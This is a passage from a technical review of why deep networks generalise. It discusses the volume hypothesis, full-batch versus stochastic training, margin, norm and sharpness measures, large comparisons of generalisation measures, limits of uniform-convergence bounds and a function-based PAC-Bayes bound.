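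Another approach is to measure the volume around a trained network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports that overfitted networks, which generalise badly, have smaller surrounding volumes. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but the volume around one solution is not the total volume of all similar solutions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that many small regions can have a large total volume. It also reports that the volume hypothesis can fail when there is little data.

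### Gradient descent without the noise

Random draws involve neither gradient descent nor the noise that random batches add to it, so a difference between SGD and random draws does not show that the noise is responsible.

In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They removed only the batch noise, by computing each step from all 50,000 training images. Test accuracy was 95.68%, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. This version still used random data augmentation, but accuracy stayed above 95% when they removed all randomness from training.

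Simply enlarging the batch was not enough. Default full-batch training gave networks that neither trained nor generalised well. Geiping and colleagues took more steps, limited the size of large gradients and added explicit regularisation. Their reasoning draws on earlier analyses, which found that SGD with small steps of size η behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(w) + (η/4) × average over batches of ‖∇L_B(w)‖²,

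where L is the training loss and L_B the loss on one batch. Full-batch gradient descent has a similar extra term, but with the gradient of the whole training loss. Suppose two examples pull a weight in opposite directions, with gradients of 3 and −3. The full gradient is zero, so full-batch training has no extra penalty there. With one example per batch, the average squared gradient is 9, so SGD is still pushed towards weights on which the examples agree. An explicit penalty can reproduce this effect without noise.

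The experiment shows that high accuracy does not require random batches. It doesn't show that plain full-batch training would find equally simple predictors, because the regularisation replaced part of what the batches did. Bartlett and colleagues used no regularisation, so the batches could have contributed to their result. But in Pakman and colleagues' study, full-batch training had higher average accuracy than random-batch training in 16 of 18 comparisons. In those small networks, at least, the advantage over random sampling did not come from the noise in the batches.

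Networks can also generalise well when trained without gradients. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that a VGG network generalised far better than a linear model with each of 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods. Chiang and colleagues used searches that change the weights without computing gradients, and found accuracy similar to SGD's on somewhat larger training sets. Such searches still improve a network step by step, so they are not necessarily equivalent to random sampling and may share some of SGD's biases. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient-free experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

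### Could random draws reproduce the random-label result?

The architectural account can explain why SGD finds more complex functions for random labels than for true ones, because any method that samples fitting functions roughly in proportion to their volume would do the same. But it does not explain why the scale of the starting weights changes SGD's accuracy so much in ReLU networks, or why SGD benefits from width when random draws do not.

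SGD's tendency to increase margins can explain its advantage over random draws on the same data. But SGD might enlarge margins by the same factor on every task, which would leave the link with task difficulty unchanged.

Deciding between these possibilities requires measuring the complexity of networks found by SGD and by random draws, each with both true and random labels. Suppose SGD typically gives a normalised margin of 4 on true labels and 2 on random labels, while random draws give 2 and 1. SGD then doubles the margin in both cases, and the architecture and data account for the whole twofold difference between true and random labels. If random draws instead gave a margin of 1 on both, the difference would come from SGD.

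No one appears to have published this comparison. Valle Pérez and colleagues varied the share of random labels, but for image data they estimated only the total volume of fits, not the complexity of individual random fits. Mingard and colleagues trained networks with SGD on 1,000 MNIST images, randomising up to half of the labels, but the networks were too large for them to predict what random sampling would find. However, their three Boolean targets differ in difficulty, and on those SGD seemed to add little.

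Peleg and Hein ran the sampling test on easier and harder pairs of classes, always with true labels. With LeNet, SGD compensated for extra depth on the easy pair of digits but not on the harder one. This gives some support to the claim about SGD, because if SGD helps more on easy tasks, it strengthens the link between complexity and difficulty. But these results are test accuracies, which cannot distinguish between fits of random labels.

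The missing comparison is feasible on a very small scale. For 16 images with random two-class labels, guess and check needs at least 65,536 attempts on average, whatever the architecture. It needs more if the network strongly favours some labellings, and a few labellings may take too many attempts to be practical. With 32 images, the minimum average rises to 4.3 billion.

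## Do the measures still work when the labels stay fixed?

Replacing true labels with random ones raises test error by tens of percentage points, so even a crude measure may reflect the change. A harder test keeps the labels fixed and varies only how the networks are built and trained. The networks' generalisation gaps then differ much less, but a measure that captures what makes a predictor generalise should still rank the networks by those gaps. Researchers ran three large comparisons of this kind between 2018 and 2020.

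### Margins at the hidden layers

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, trained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the width, dropout and weight decay, and switched batch normalisation and data augmentation on and off. Test accuracy ranged from 60% to 90.5%, and the generalisation gap from 1 to 35 percentage points.

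They measured margins inside the network as well as at its input. A hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, which the later layers then classify, so this list also lies at some distance from a decision boundary. The exact distance is too hard to compute, but a good approximation is

distance ≈ (f_correct − f_rival) / ‖∇f_correct − ∇f_rival‖,

where f_correct is the score for the correct class and f_rival the highest score for any other class. The gradients show how fast the two scores change as the layer's numbers change. To remove the scale, they divided the distance by the square root of the layer's total variation, which is the sum of the variances of its numbers across the training set. If one layer's weights double and the next layer's halve, the distance and the divisor both double, so their ratio stays the same.

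Spectral complexity depends only on the weights and allows for the worst possible input. The 2018 method uses the network's actual slope at each training example. In the two-layer example used earlier to compute spectral complexity, the input (1, 1) has a margin of 5, and the slope there is √37, or about 6.08. The estimated distance is therefore 0.82, which is the true distance to the boundary, whereas the product of spectral norms guaranteed only 0.42. The total variation of the two training inputs is 0.25, so the normalised margin is 0.82/0.5, or about 1.64. Adding the idle hidden unit does not change this value, although it cut the spectrally normalised margins by a factor of almost five. (Margins measured at the hidden layer would shrink if the idle unit's value varied between examples.)

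Jiang and colleagues summarised each layer's margins by five numbers: the median, the two quartiles and an outer limit on each side. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the generalisation gap from the logarithms of these numbers. The table shows the adjusted R², which is the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains, with a penalty for using more numbers.

| Margins used | Numbers per network | Adjusted R² |
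|---|---|---|
| Input and three hidden layers | 20 | 0.94 |
| The same, without dividing by total variation | 20 | 0.89 |
| The best four of the 20 numbers | 4 | 0.89 |
| Best single layer | 5 | 0.86 |
| Output margins divided by spectral complexity | 5 | 0.73 |

The hidden-layer margins did better even with fewer numbers, though they had some advantage because the best four were chosen afterwards. When the regression predicted the gaps of networks it was not fitted to, R² was 0.90 with all 20 numbers and 0.70 with the spectral version.

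The spectral result of 0.73 is weaker support for Bartlett and colleagues than it looks. The regression learned the weight of each number, including its sign, from networks whose gaps were already known, so the result shows that spectrally normalised margins carry information about the gap, but not that larger margins went with smaller gaps. The networks also differed in how well they fitted their training data, because strong weight decay limited the fit of some of them. The labels may not have been entirely fixed either. The main text mentions networks trained with 20% of the labels corrupted, although the settings listed in the appendix account for all 216 networks without any corruption.

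### Ranking networks trained to the same loss

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures in a more controlled way. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. This gave 2,187 combinations, and with repeated runs and a second dataset of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, because differences in training loss could otherwise have predicted the generalisation gap by themselves.

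They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation,

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs,

which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an uninformative one and −1 for a reversed one. A measure can get a good score just by reflecting one influential setting. In these data, a measure that tracked depth perfectly and otherwise guessed would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over the groups and over the seven settings. By this controlled score, the depth-only measure gets 0.11. For comparison, the true gap with random noise of two percentage points added gets 0.487.

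The table gives rank correlations for six measures. The dropout, depth and width columns compare networks that differ only in that setting.

| Measure | Dropout | Depth | Width | All pairs | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.762 | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.833 | 0.526 | −0.166 | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Length of all the weights together | −0.516 | 0.330 | −0.170 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
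| Path norm | 0.270 | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Worst-case sharpness | −0.359 | 0.816 | 0.185 | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.148 | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The spectral-norm bound, which resembles that of Bartlett and colleagues, tended to rank networks in reverse. Its τ was −0.537, which means it ordered only about 23% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. The correlation was negative for all seven settings, most strongly for depth. Deeper networks in this collection usually had smaller gaps, but every extra layer adds a factor to the product of spectral norms. If each layer has a spectral norm of 2, three more layers make the product eight times as large.

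Depth explains only part of the failure. Increasing dropout usually narrowed the gap but raised most of the norms. Jiang and colleagues also tested parts of the spectral bound separately and tried different reference matrices. Using zero instead of the starting weights as the reference improved the score, but it stayed negative.

The spectral bound was still informative if we ignore whether higher values go with larger or smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues computed how much knowing which of two networks has the higher value of a measure reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap. By this test, the spectral bound was the most informative norm-based measure in the table, mainly because it reflects depth. A regression like the one from 2018 could use such a measure by giving it a negative weight.

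Sharpness did best, especially when each weight could change in proportion to its size. This nearly reverses the random-label result, where norms divided by the margin ranked the networks correctly and worst-case sharpness alone sometimes failed. The sharpness score in the table combines the weights' length with the change they can tolerate, but leaving out the length made no significant difference.

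### Are random labels a fair test?

Jiang and colleagues deliberately kept the labels fixed. They warn that a correlation found in an unrepresentative set of networks may not hold for typical ones, and give the example of training with different proportions of random labels, which "artificially changes the dataset".

Random labels raise both the generalisation gap and the amount of information a network must store, so the gap and the complexity measure can rise together even if neither affects the other. Such a measure may reflect only how much noise a network has memorised, which is little help in choosing between two networks that both fit the true labels, one trained with dropout and the other without. A training setting can also affect both the gap and the measure, which is why Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings rather than just one or two.

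This objection seriously weakens the random-label results as evidence that spectral complexity explains generalisation. It weakens the claim that complexity tracks task difficulty less, because that claim is about what happens when the task changes, which experiments with fixed labels cannot test. But fully random labels are an extreme case of difficulty, and comparisons between ordinary datasets are of more practical interest. The evidence on ordinary datasets was mixed from the start, since Bartlett and colleagues found similar normalised margins for CIFAR-100 and for CIFAR-10 with random labels.

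### Worst cases instead of averages

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) accepts the need for large controlled comparisons but objects to averaging the results. It argues that a theory of generalisation should hold under all the conditions it is meant to cover, and that a good average can hide conditions where the theory fails completely.

Dziugaite and colleagues trained about 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset, varying the learning rate, width, depth, dataset and training-set size. Each comparison used ten runs of each of two settings that differed in only one respect, such as a depth of two or three blocks of layers. A measure's error was the share of pairs of runs, one from each setting, that it put in the wrong order. They discarded differences in test error too small to distinguish from chance, and judged each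 measure by the comparison where its error was highest.

None of the 24 measures passed. Over more than 1.6 million pairs, every measure predicted the wrong direction for every random seed in at least one comparison. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth increased from three blocks to four but failed completely when it increased from four to five. Norm-based measures did best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. Width had so little effect on test error that only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained after the noise filter.

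The worst-case standard is strict because a measure fails if it does badly on even one of thousands of comparisons. Some measures had low error on most comparisons. But the spectral measures also did poorly on average, as they had in 2019, so they fail by either standard. The path norm did well on average in both studies.

Even the average results depend on which networks are in the collection. In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 much better than a coin toss on average, whereas the path norm had scored 0.934 for depth in 2019. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout and none of the 2020 networks did, which may partly explain the difference.

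How well a measure works also depends on the test images. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted or perturbed ones. A measure that ranked networks well on clean test images did not reliably do so on altered ones, and no family of measures was best in every case. Because the training data stayed the same, a measure computed only from the network and its training data could not reflect the change in test images.

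### How a norm can predict error without causing it

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to explain why a measure can work under some conditions but not others. This linear classifier chooses the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If the nearest examples lie 0.5 from the boundary, w has length 2, and if they lie 0.1 away, it has length 10. A long vector therefore means the classes are close together, which usually makes new examples harder to classify. A provable bound on test error rises with the length of w, and this bound may predict the error well.

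But the length of w has no effect on the error. Multiplying w by ten after training makes the bound ten times as large, while every prediction stays the same. The length predicts the error only because the data and the training rule together determine the length. If someone changes the length in another way, it no longer predicts the error. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that bounds of this kind are still useful, but that nobody should expect them to predict error under every intervention.

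Rescaling w leaves a normalised margin unchanged, so testing whether that margin affects the error requires changing it in another way. Farhang and colleagues, who had trained networks on random labels to have larger normalised margins than networks trained on true labels, also varied the margin with the labels fixed. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images and changed either the scale of the starting weights, the margin that training aimed for, or the normalised margin directly. Larger normalised margins went with higher test accuracy in all three experiments, and the three curves of accuracy against margin nearly coincided. This is good evidence that some normalised margins affect generalisation in ordinary training, but the results do not show that spectral complexity works, because they normalised by Frobenius norms.

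A model of very wide networks suggests why. Suppose a network with random weights of scale σ and L layers fits its training labels with margin γ. Its score for a new image is then

γ·C₁ + random noise of standard deviation σ^L·√C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the data and the architecture. Raising γ/σ^L, which acts as the normalised margin, makes the signal larger relative to the noise. Averaging many networks with small margins should have the same effect, and Farhang and colleagues found that it did. The model also fits their random-label result. When the labels are random, C₁ contains no information about the correct class of a new image, so a larger margin only makes the guesses more confident.

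However, networks with the same normalised margins did not always have the same test accuracy. In another experiment, Farhang and colleagues drew small networks at random until each classified five MNIST images correctly. They then used gradient descent to train a twin of each network with the same weight norms and the same outputs on those five images. At some widths, the average test accuracy across 1,000 pairs differed clearly between the random networks and their twins. The training method must therefore affect test accuracy through something other than normalised margins.

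### Sharpness and complexity taken together

Neyshabur and colleagues argued in 2017 that sharpness is meaningful only alongside a norm. The 2019 comparison seemed to count against this, because its combined measures did little better than sharpness alone. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that the problem was combining the two quantities into a single number with a fixed formula.

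Their test compares pairs of networks without using a formula. If network A is both less sharp and less complex than network B, then A should have the smaller gap, defined here as test loss minus training loss, not a difference in error rates. The contradiction rate is the share of such pairs in which A has the larger gap. For example, if this happens in two of three pairs, the rate is 67%. An uninformative measure would score about 50%.

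Cheng and colleagues paired four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. The most successful complexity measure was the function norm, which is the overall size of the network's scores on a fixed set of examples after subtracting each example's average score. It depends only on what the network computes, so idle units and rescaled layers cannot affect it. The table gives contradiction rates in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Sharpness here is the average rise in loss when every weight is randomly changed by about half its size.

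| Complexity measure | ResNet18 | VGG13 | ResNet18, no batch normalisation | VGG13, no batch normalisation | Four architectures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function norm | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Length of all the weights | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 29.9 |
| Path norm | 8.6 | 16.8 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 36.8 |
| Product of spectral norms | 14.0 | 21.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 28.2 |

These rates are much more encouraging than the earlier scores, but the product of spectral norms contributes little to the improvement. When Cheng and colleagues paired it with the curvature of the loss under very small weight changes, the contradiction rate rose to between 54% and 81% for the four single architectures. They also fitted linear regressions to the gap, and in three of the four architectures, the regression with the sharpness measure from the table gave the spectral norms a negative coefficient, the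 same wrong direction as in 2019.

The method has two limitations. It cannot compare two networks when one is sharper and the other is more complex, so a low contradiction rate does not give a full ranking. The function norm may also succeed partly because the method uses loss instead of error. Larger scores can raise the test loss without adding any mistakes, as happened in the long training run of Soudry and colleagues.

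Generalisation in some networks also remained unexplained. For a wide residual network without batch normalisation, the function norm paired with the same sharpness measure had a contradiction rate of 31.3%, and no other pair of measures did well. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would explain these cases or whether generalisation depends on a third factor.

### Must a bound rank training settings?

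A defender of spectral complexity can reply that these comparisons are the wrong test. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, list seven things a theory of generalisation should ideally do, including tracking the difficulty of the data and distinguishing between optimisers and their settings. They argue that the right test depends on the theory's purpose, and note that the 2019 comparison did not systematically vary the data.

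Their own bound shows that a measure can have one of the two abilities without the other. It uses the probability that random weights fit the training labels, so it does not depend on the optimiser. Across 19 architectures and five image datasets, it tracked changes in the data and many of the differences between architectures, but not the effect of the optimiser or of width.

A measure can also succeed with fixed labels and still fail to reflect difficulty. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined a PAC-Bayes measure that combines the length of the weights with the amount of noise they tolerate. Its controlled score of 0.360 was among the better results in the 2019 comparison. But when Zhang and Louis trained the same residual network with the same settings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measure's values were nearly identical, although test error clearly differed.

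There is also a mathematical reason not to expect one measure to work in every setting. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that when networks have more capacity than the data can constrain, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained predictor can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. However, a bound that is far from the true error could still rank networks correctly.

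The reply is fair for the descriptive half of the claim by Bartlett and colleagues. They used the same architecture and training settings for every dataset, so a measure that ranks settings badly could still compare their tasks. But spectral complexity often ranks training settings backwards, which is worse than having a correlation near zero, so a comparison between tasks can mislead if the settings also differ. The choice of settings can matter even when the same settings are used at every noise level. Zhang and Louis found that changing the learning rate reversed the path norm's trend with label noise.

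The reply does not support the causal half of the claim, that SGD selects predictors whose complexity fits the task. Showing this requires a measure that responds to both the task and the optimiser's contribution. Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound tracks task difficulty without using any information about SGD, which fits the view that the architecture and the data produce much of the pattern.

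## Sample size, learning rate and optimiser

A larger training set usually lowers test error, so a measure that explains generalisation should not rise as examples are added. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether norm-based bounds meet this requirement by changing the number of training examples while keeping the task and its true labels the same.

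### More data, larger bounds

In their main experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. They stopped training when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Because this fixes the margin, any change in the bounds comes from the weights or the number of examples, m.

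| Quantity | Change with m | Effect of ten times as many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | m^−0.43 | Falls by a factor of 2.7 |
| Distance from the starting weights | At least m^0.4 | Rises by a factor of at least 2.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | About m | Rises by a factor of about 10 |
| Bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues | At least m^0.68 | Rise by a factor of at least 4.8 |

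Both bounds divide by √m, but the norms grow fast enough to outweigh this. Because the raw margin is fixed, the normalised margin shrinks by the same factor as the bound grows. Judged by normalised margins, MNIST would therefore look harder with 60,000 images than with 6,000, although the digits are the same and the network makes fewer mistakes. (Nagarajan and Kolter used the starting weights as reference matrices, where the 2017 experiments used zero.)

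Neyshabur and colleagues had expected complexity to grow in proportion to the number of examples only with random labels, but here the product of spectral norms grew that fast with true labels.

The growth occurred with more than one width and more than one loss. The bounds grew as m^0.94 with 128 units per layer and as m^0.79 with 2,000. With a squared loss, the product of spectral norms still grew at about m^0.3, so the endless weight growth that cross-entropy causes is not the only reason. The growth did depend on depth. In a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds fell slightly, as m^−0.066, while test error fell as m^−0.35.

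Batch size mattered more. With 32 examples per batch, the bounds fell as m^−0.23, about half as fast as test error on a logarithmic scale. When Nagarajan and Kolter fixed the training set at 16,384 images and varied only the batch size, smaller batches raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude and slightly lowered test error.

This fits poorly with the claim that SGD selects simple predictors. Smaller batches make SGD noisier, and in this experiment they produced networks that were far more complex by these measures and slightly better at predicting new digits. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that noisier updates move the weights further from their starting point.

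Much of that movement seems to have little to do with the task. When two networks were trained from the same starting weights on separate samples of MNIST, the distance between their final weights grew with m, much like the distance from the start. Changing only the order of the same examples had a similar effect. Yet all the networks on the straight line between two such solutions had about the same test error as the solutions.

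### A simple rule with noise around it

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear example, whose weights can be calculated exactly, to show how a classifier can predict well even when these bounds fail. Each input has two parts. The first part, x₁, completely determines the label. It equals 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second part, x₂, consists of D random numbers that are independent of the label, and D is much larger than m. Each number comes from a Gaussian with variance 32/D, so the squared length of x₂ is about 32.

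The weights start at zero. Training takes one gradient step per example, which adds the input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. After m examples the two parts of the weights are

w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = the sum of y·x₂ over the training examples.

The first part has learned the true rule. The second is a pile of noise from the training inputs.

The classifier is right when y(w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂) is positive. The first term is always 2m × 2 × 1/m = 4. The second term adds about 32 if the input was in the training set, because w₂ then contains that input's own noise. Otherwise it adds very little, because the input's noise is almost at right angles to w₂. The table gives typical values when D is 1,000 times m.

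| Input | From the rule | From the noise | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | About 32 | About 36 | Right |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | About 4 | Almost always right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | About −32 | About −28 | Wrong |

The classifier gets a new example wrong only when the noise is about four standard deviations from zero, which happens about four times in 100,000. But changing the sign of every x₂ in the training set, while leaving x₁ and the labels alone, produces a set on which the classifier gets every example wrong.

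### Why a bound for every classifier fails

Most of the bounds discussed so far, including that of Bartlett and colleagues, rest on uniform convergence. They limit the gap between test and training error for every classifier in some class at once, including whichever one training returns. A smaller class gives a tighter bound. Nagarajan and Kolter used the smallest class that makes sense, which contains only the classifiers that gradient descent returns on this task. Nearly all of these classifiers have tiny test errors.

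A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ can fail on datasets with total probability at most δ, but these must be the same datasets for every classifier. Let S be a typical training set and S′ the same set with the sign of its noise reversed. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so S′ is as likely as S. To fail on at least one member of every such pair, the bound would have to fail on half of all datasets.

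If δ is small, some pairs therefore still have both members included. The classifier trained on S has a test error near zero and an error of 100% on S′. A uniform bound must cover the gap between these two errors, so it can't be much below 100%. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this for δ below 1/4 and showed that existing PAC-Bayes bounds fail in the same way. Their proof covers bounds that limit the gap in both directions. A bound that only limited how far test error can exceed training error might avoid this problem, but they knew of no easy way to make the existing techniques one-sided.

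In this example, the squared length of w₁ is 4m and that of w₂ is about 32m, so noise accounts for eight ninths of the squared norm of the weights. The norm itself is about 6√m, which grows with the training set even though the rule never changes. A standard margin bound for linear classifiers divides this norm by the margin times √m, so the bound stays constant however much data one adds.

Nagarajan and Kolter considered only true labels, but the same arithmetic works for random ones. With random labels, the contributions to w₁ nearly cancel, while w₂ keeps its length. The margin on the training examples drops from about 36 to about 32, and the length of the weights from 6√m to about 5.7√m. The normalised margin is therefore 6/√m with true labels and about 5.7/√m with random labels. It falls by only 6%, while test error rises from almost zero to 50%. The normalised margin still ranks the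 two classifiers correctly, but nearly all of its value comes from memorised noise that is the same in both.

Deleting w₂ would leave a simple classifier with the same rule and a small bound. But that bound would apply to the simplified classifier, and Nagarajan and Kolter's result rules out using uniform convergence to extend it to the original.

### Does this happen in neural networks?

A second construction used a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, trained by SGD with batches of 64. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. Test error fell as m^−0.5. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were about 65,000. Its decision boundary ran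 between the spheres in most places but bent around the training points.

They conjecture that in networks with more weights than the data require, SGD generally finds fits that are simple on a large scale but irregular close to the training examples. If so, weight norms may mostly measure the irregularities rather than the simplicity that makes the predictions good.

The conjecture goes well beyond the evidence. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2, the network also classified the moved points correctly, so this argument did not apply. Nagarajan and Kolter also accept that uniform convergence may work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

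They also tested on MNIST whether networks inflate their scores around the training points without bending the boundary. If so, training margins would be much larger than margins on new images, as in the linear example. The gap between average training and test margins shrank as m^−0.33, slightly more slowly than test error, so inflated margins explain only a small part of why the bounds grow.

### When the learning rate reverses the trend

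In a position paper (2025, revised 2026), Zhang and Louis varied both the labels and the training settings. They trained a 50-layer residual network, ResNet-50, on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images sorted into two groups, and raised the share of corrupted labels step by step. As this share rose, the path norm under Adam moved in opposite directions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01.

The results for SGD with momentum were also inconsistent. At a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as more labels were corrupted. At 0.1, it was close to zero and rose with corruption. Either experiment alone would have led to a confident conclusion about difficulty and complexity that the other contradicted.

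The standard PAC-Bayes measure that had done well in the 2019 comparison did not reverse, but it was not very useful. At a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 under Adam as the labels became noisier and stayed between about 12 and 13 under SGD with momentum, so changing the optimiser affected it several times more than corrupting the labels did.

Zhang and Louis plotted spectral and margin measures against training-set size, and the shapes of these learning curves also depended on the learning rate or optimiser. For a DenseNet trained on Fashion-MNIST with Adam, the spectral distance from the starting weights fell and then rose sharply at a learning rate of 0.001, but had no such upturn at 0.01. For a fully connected network, the inverse of the margin fell steadily with SGD with momentum, but had a bump at around 1,000 examples with Adam. In both comparisons the accuracy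 curves stayed close together.

Zhang and Louis compared pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The networks covered three architectures, two datasets, seven learning rates, two optimisers and different stopping rules. For each measure, they calculated the typical ratio of the larger value to the smaller value in a pair.

| Measure | Typical ratio between equally accurate networks |
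|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Standard PAC-Bayes measure | 1.7 |
| Path norm divided by the margin | 2.6 |
| Distance from the starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms divided by the margin | About 10²⁸ |

The last figure is extreme because the product compounds the differences across layers. If the spectral norm of every layer in a 50-layer network triples, the product grows by a factor of 3⁵⁰, nearly 10²⁴. For the shallowest of the three architectures, trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio was only about 36. Dividing by the margin barely helped. Most of the variation came from the training settings, and little came from differences between random starts.

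Normalisation layers make complexity measures that depend on the size of the weights more arbitrary. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant leaves the predictions unchanged, so the margins do not grow to offset larger weights. Zhang and Louis proved that if this holds for all the trained weights, raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay to match gives exactly the same function after every step, but with ever larger weights. If the weights grow by an extra 0.05% per step, after 10,000 steps they are about 150 times as large as they would otherwise be. In their test on MNIST, this raised path norms and PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude while test error hardly changed. The AlexNet of 2017 had no normalisation layers, so its spectral complexity was probably less arbitrary than these results suggest.

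Low variation is not enough to make a measure useful. The number of weights is perfectly stable, and says nothing about the labels.

### A bound built on functions

Zhang and Louis contrast these measures with a bound that needs no trained network. This bound, which Valle-Pérez and Louis had tested across architectures and datasets, depends on P, the probability that a network with random weights classifies all m training examples correctly.

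A function with a test error above ε has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting m random examples. If P is much larger than (1 − ε)^m, functions that bad can make up only a small part of the random networks that fit, so most of the fits must have a test error below ε. Leaving out some small terms, this gives

test error ≤ 1 − P^(1/m).

For a fully connected network and 10,000 MNIST images in two groups, the bound on the error rate was 14.2%, which corresponds to a probability P of about 10^−660 for the labelling. For a labelling with the average probability, about 10^−3,010, the formula gives 50%, the error rate of guessing.

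A probability of 10^−660 is too small to measure by sampling, so the calculation uses the Gaussian process that corresponds to a network with random weights. Its outputs for any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the network's architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two images are correlated. P is the probability that every output has the sign that matches its label, and it is approximated numerically.

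If the outputs for two images have a correlation of 0.9, random weights make both outputs positive with probability 0.43, but make the first positive and the second negative with probability only 0.07. At zero correlation, both probabilities are 0.25. P is therefore high when images that the architecture treats as similar have the same label, and corrupting labels lowers it.

In Zhang and Louis's experiments, the bound rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels. It also ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly, which the standard PAC-Bayes measure did not do with either optimiser.

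Part of the response to corruption is unavoidable for any valid bound, so the correct order of the datasets is better evidence.

Zhang and Louis also made the task harder without changing the labels, by rearranging the pixels of MNIST images. They used either one permutation for all images or independent random permutations that destroyed the usable signal. The table shows test error and the function-based bound for ResNet-50, both in per cent.

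| Pixels | Optimiser | Test error | Function-based bound | Path norm | Standard PAC-Bayes measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SGD | 2.2 | 10.1 | 2,980 | 15.4 |
| Original | Adam | 1.6 | 10.1 | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Same rearrangement | SGD | 6.0 | 17.0 | 3,375 | 13.5 |
| Same rearrangement | Adam | 4.6 | 17.0 | 0.02 | 4.1 |
| Independent rearrangements | SGD | 46.0 | 50.4 | 117 | 13.8 |
| Independent rearrangements | Adam | 43.7 | 50.4 | 0.08 | 4.2 |

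With SGD, the path norm fell by a factor of about 25 when the images lost their signal, and the PAC-Bayes measure fell slightly, though both should have risen. The function-based bound rose each time test error did, and it also reflected the architecture. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, and its bound stayed at 14.2%. The same change raised both the error and the bound of a convolutional network, because such networks rely on neighbouring pixels.

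### What the function-based bound leaves out

*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that the bound does not account for the smaller differences in test error that come from the optimiser's settings. The bound also fails when researchers add an "attack set" of extra examples meant to push the network towards a bad fit, because the network then generalises worse while the probability P for the original training set stays the same.

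Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that the proof strictly applies only to networks sampled at random from those that fit the data. Using it for networks trained by SGD assumes that SGD finds functions similar to those found by random sampling, which is close to assuming the volume hypothesis. They defend this assumption by noting that the bound predicted how the test error of SGD-trained networks falls with more data.

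Zhang and Louis answer three objections to their argument. One is that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, because the optimiser helps determine which function the network learns. They agree that a measure should respond when the function changes, but they object to measures that swing widely while predictions and test error stay almost the same. They propose comparing networks at matched points, such as when each first fits all its training data.

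For the causal claim about SGD, which needs a measure that responds to the optimiser, this objection has more force than their reply allows.

Another objection is that better versions of the measures, such as normalised sharpness or the whole distribution of margins, would be stable. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested normalised and margin-based versions and still found reversals. But their scores partly support the critics. The inverse margin varied little between equally accurate networks, and so did a PAC-Bayes measure that scales the noise to the size of each weight, with a typical ratio of 1.1.

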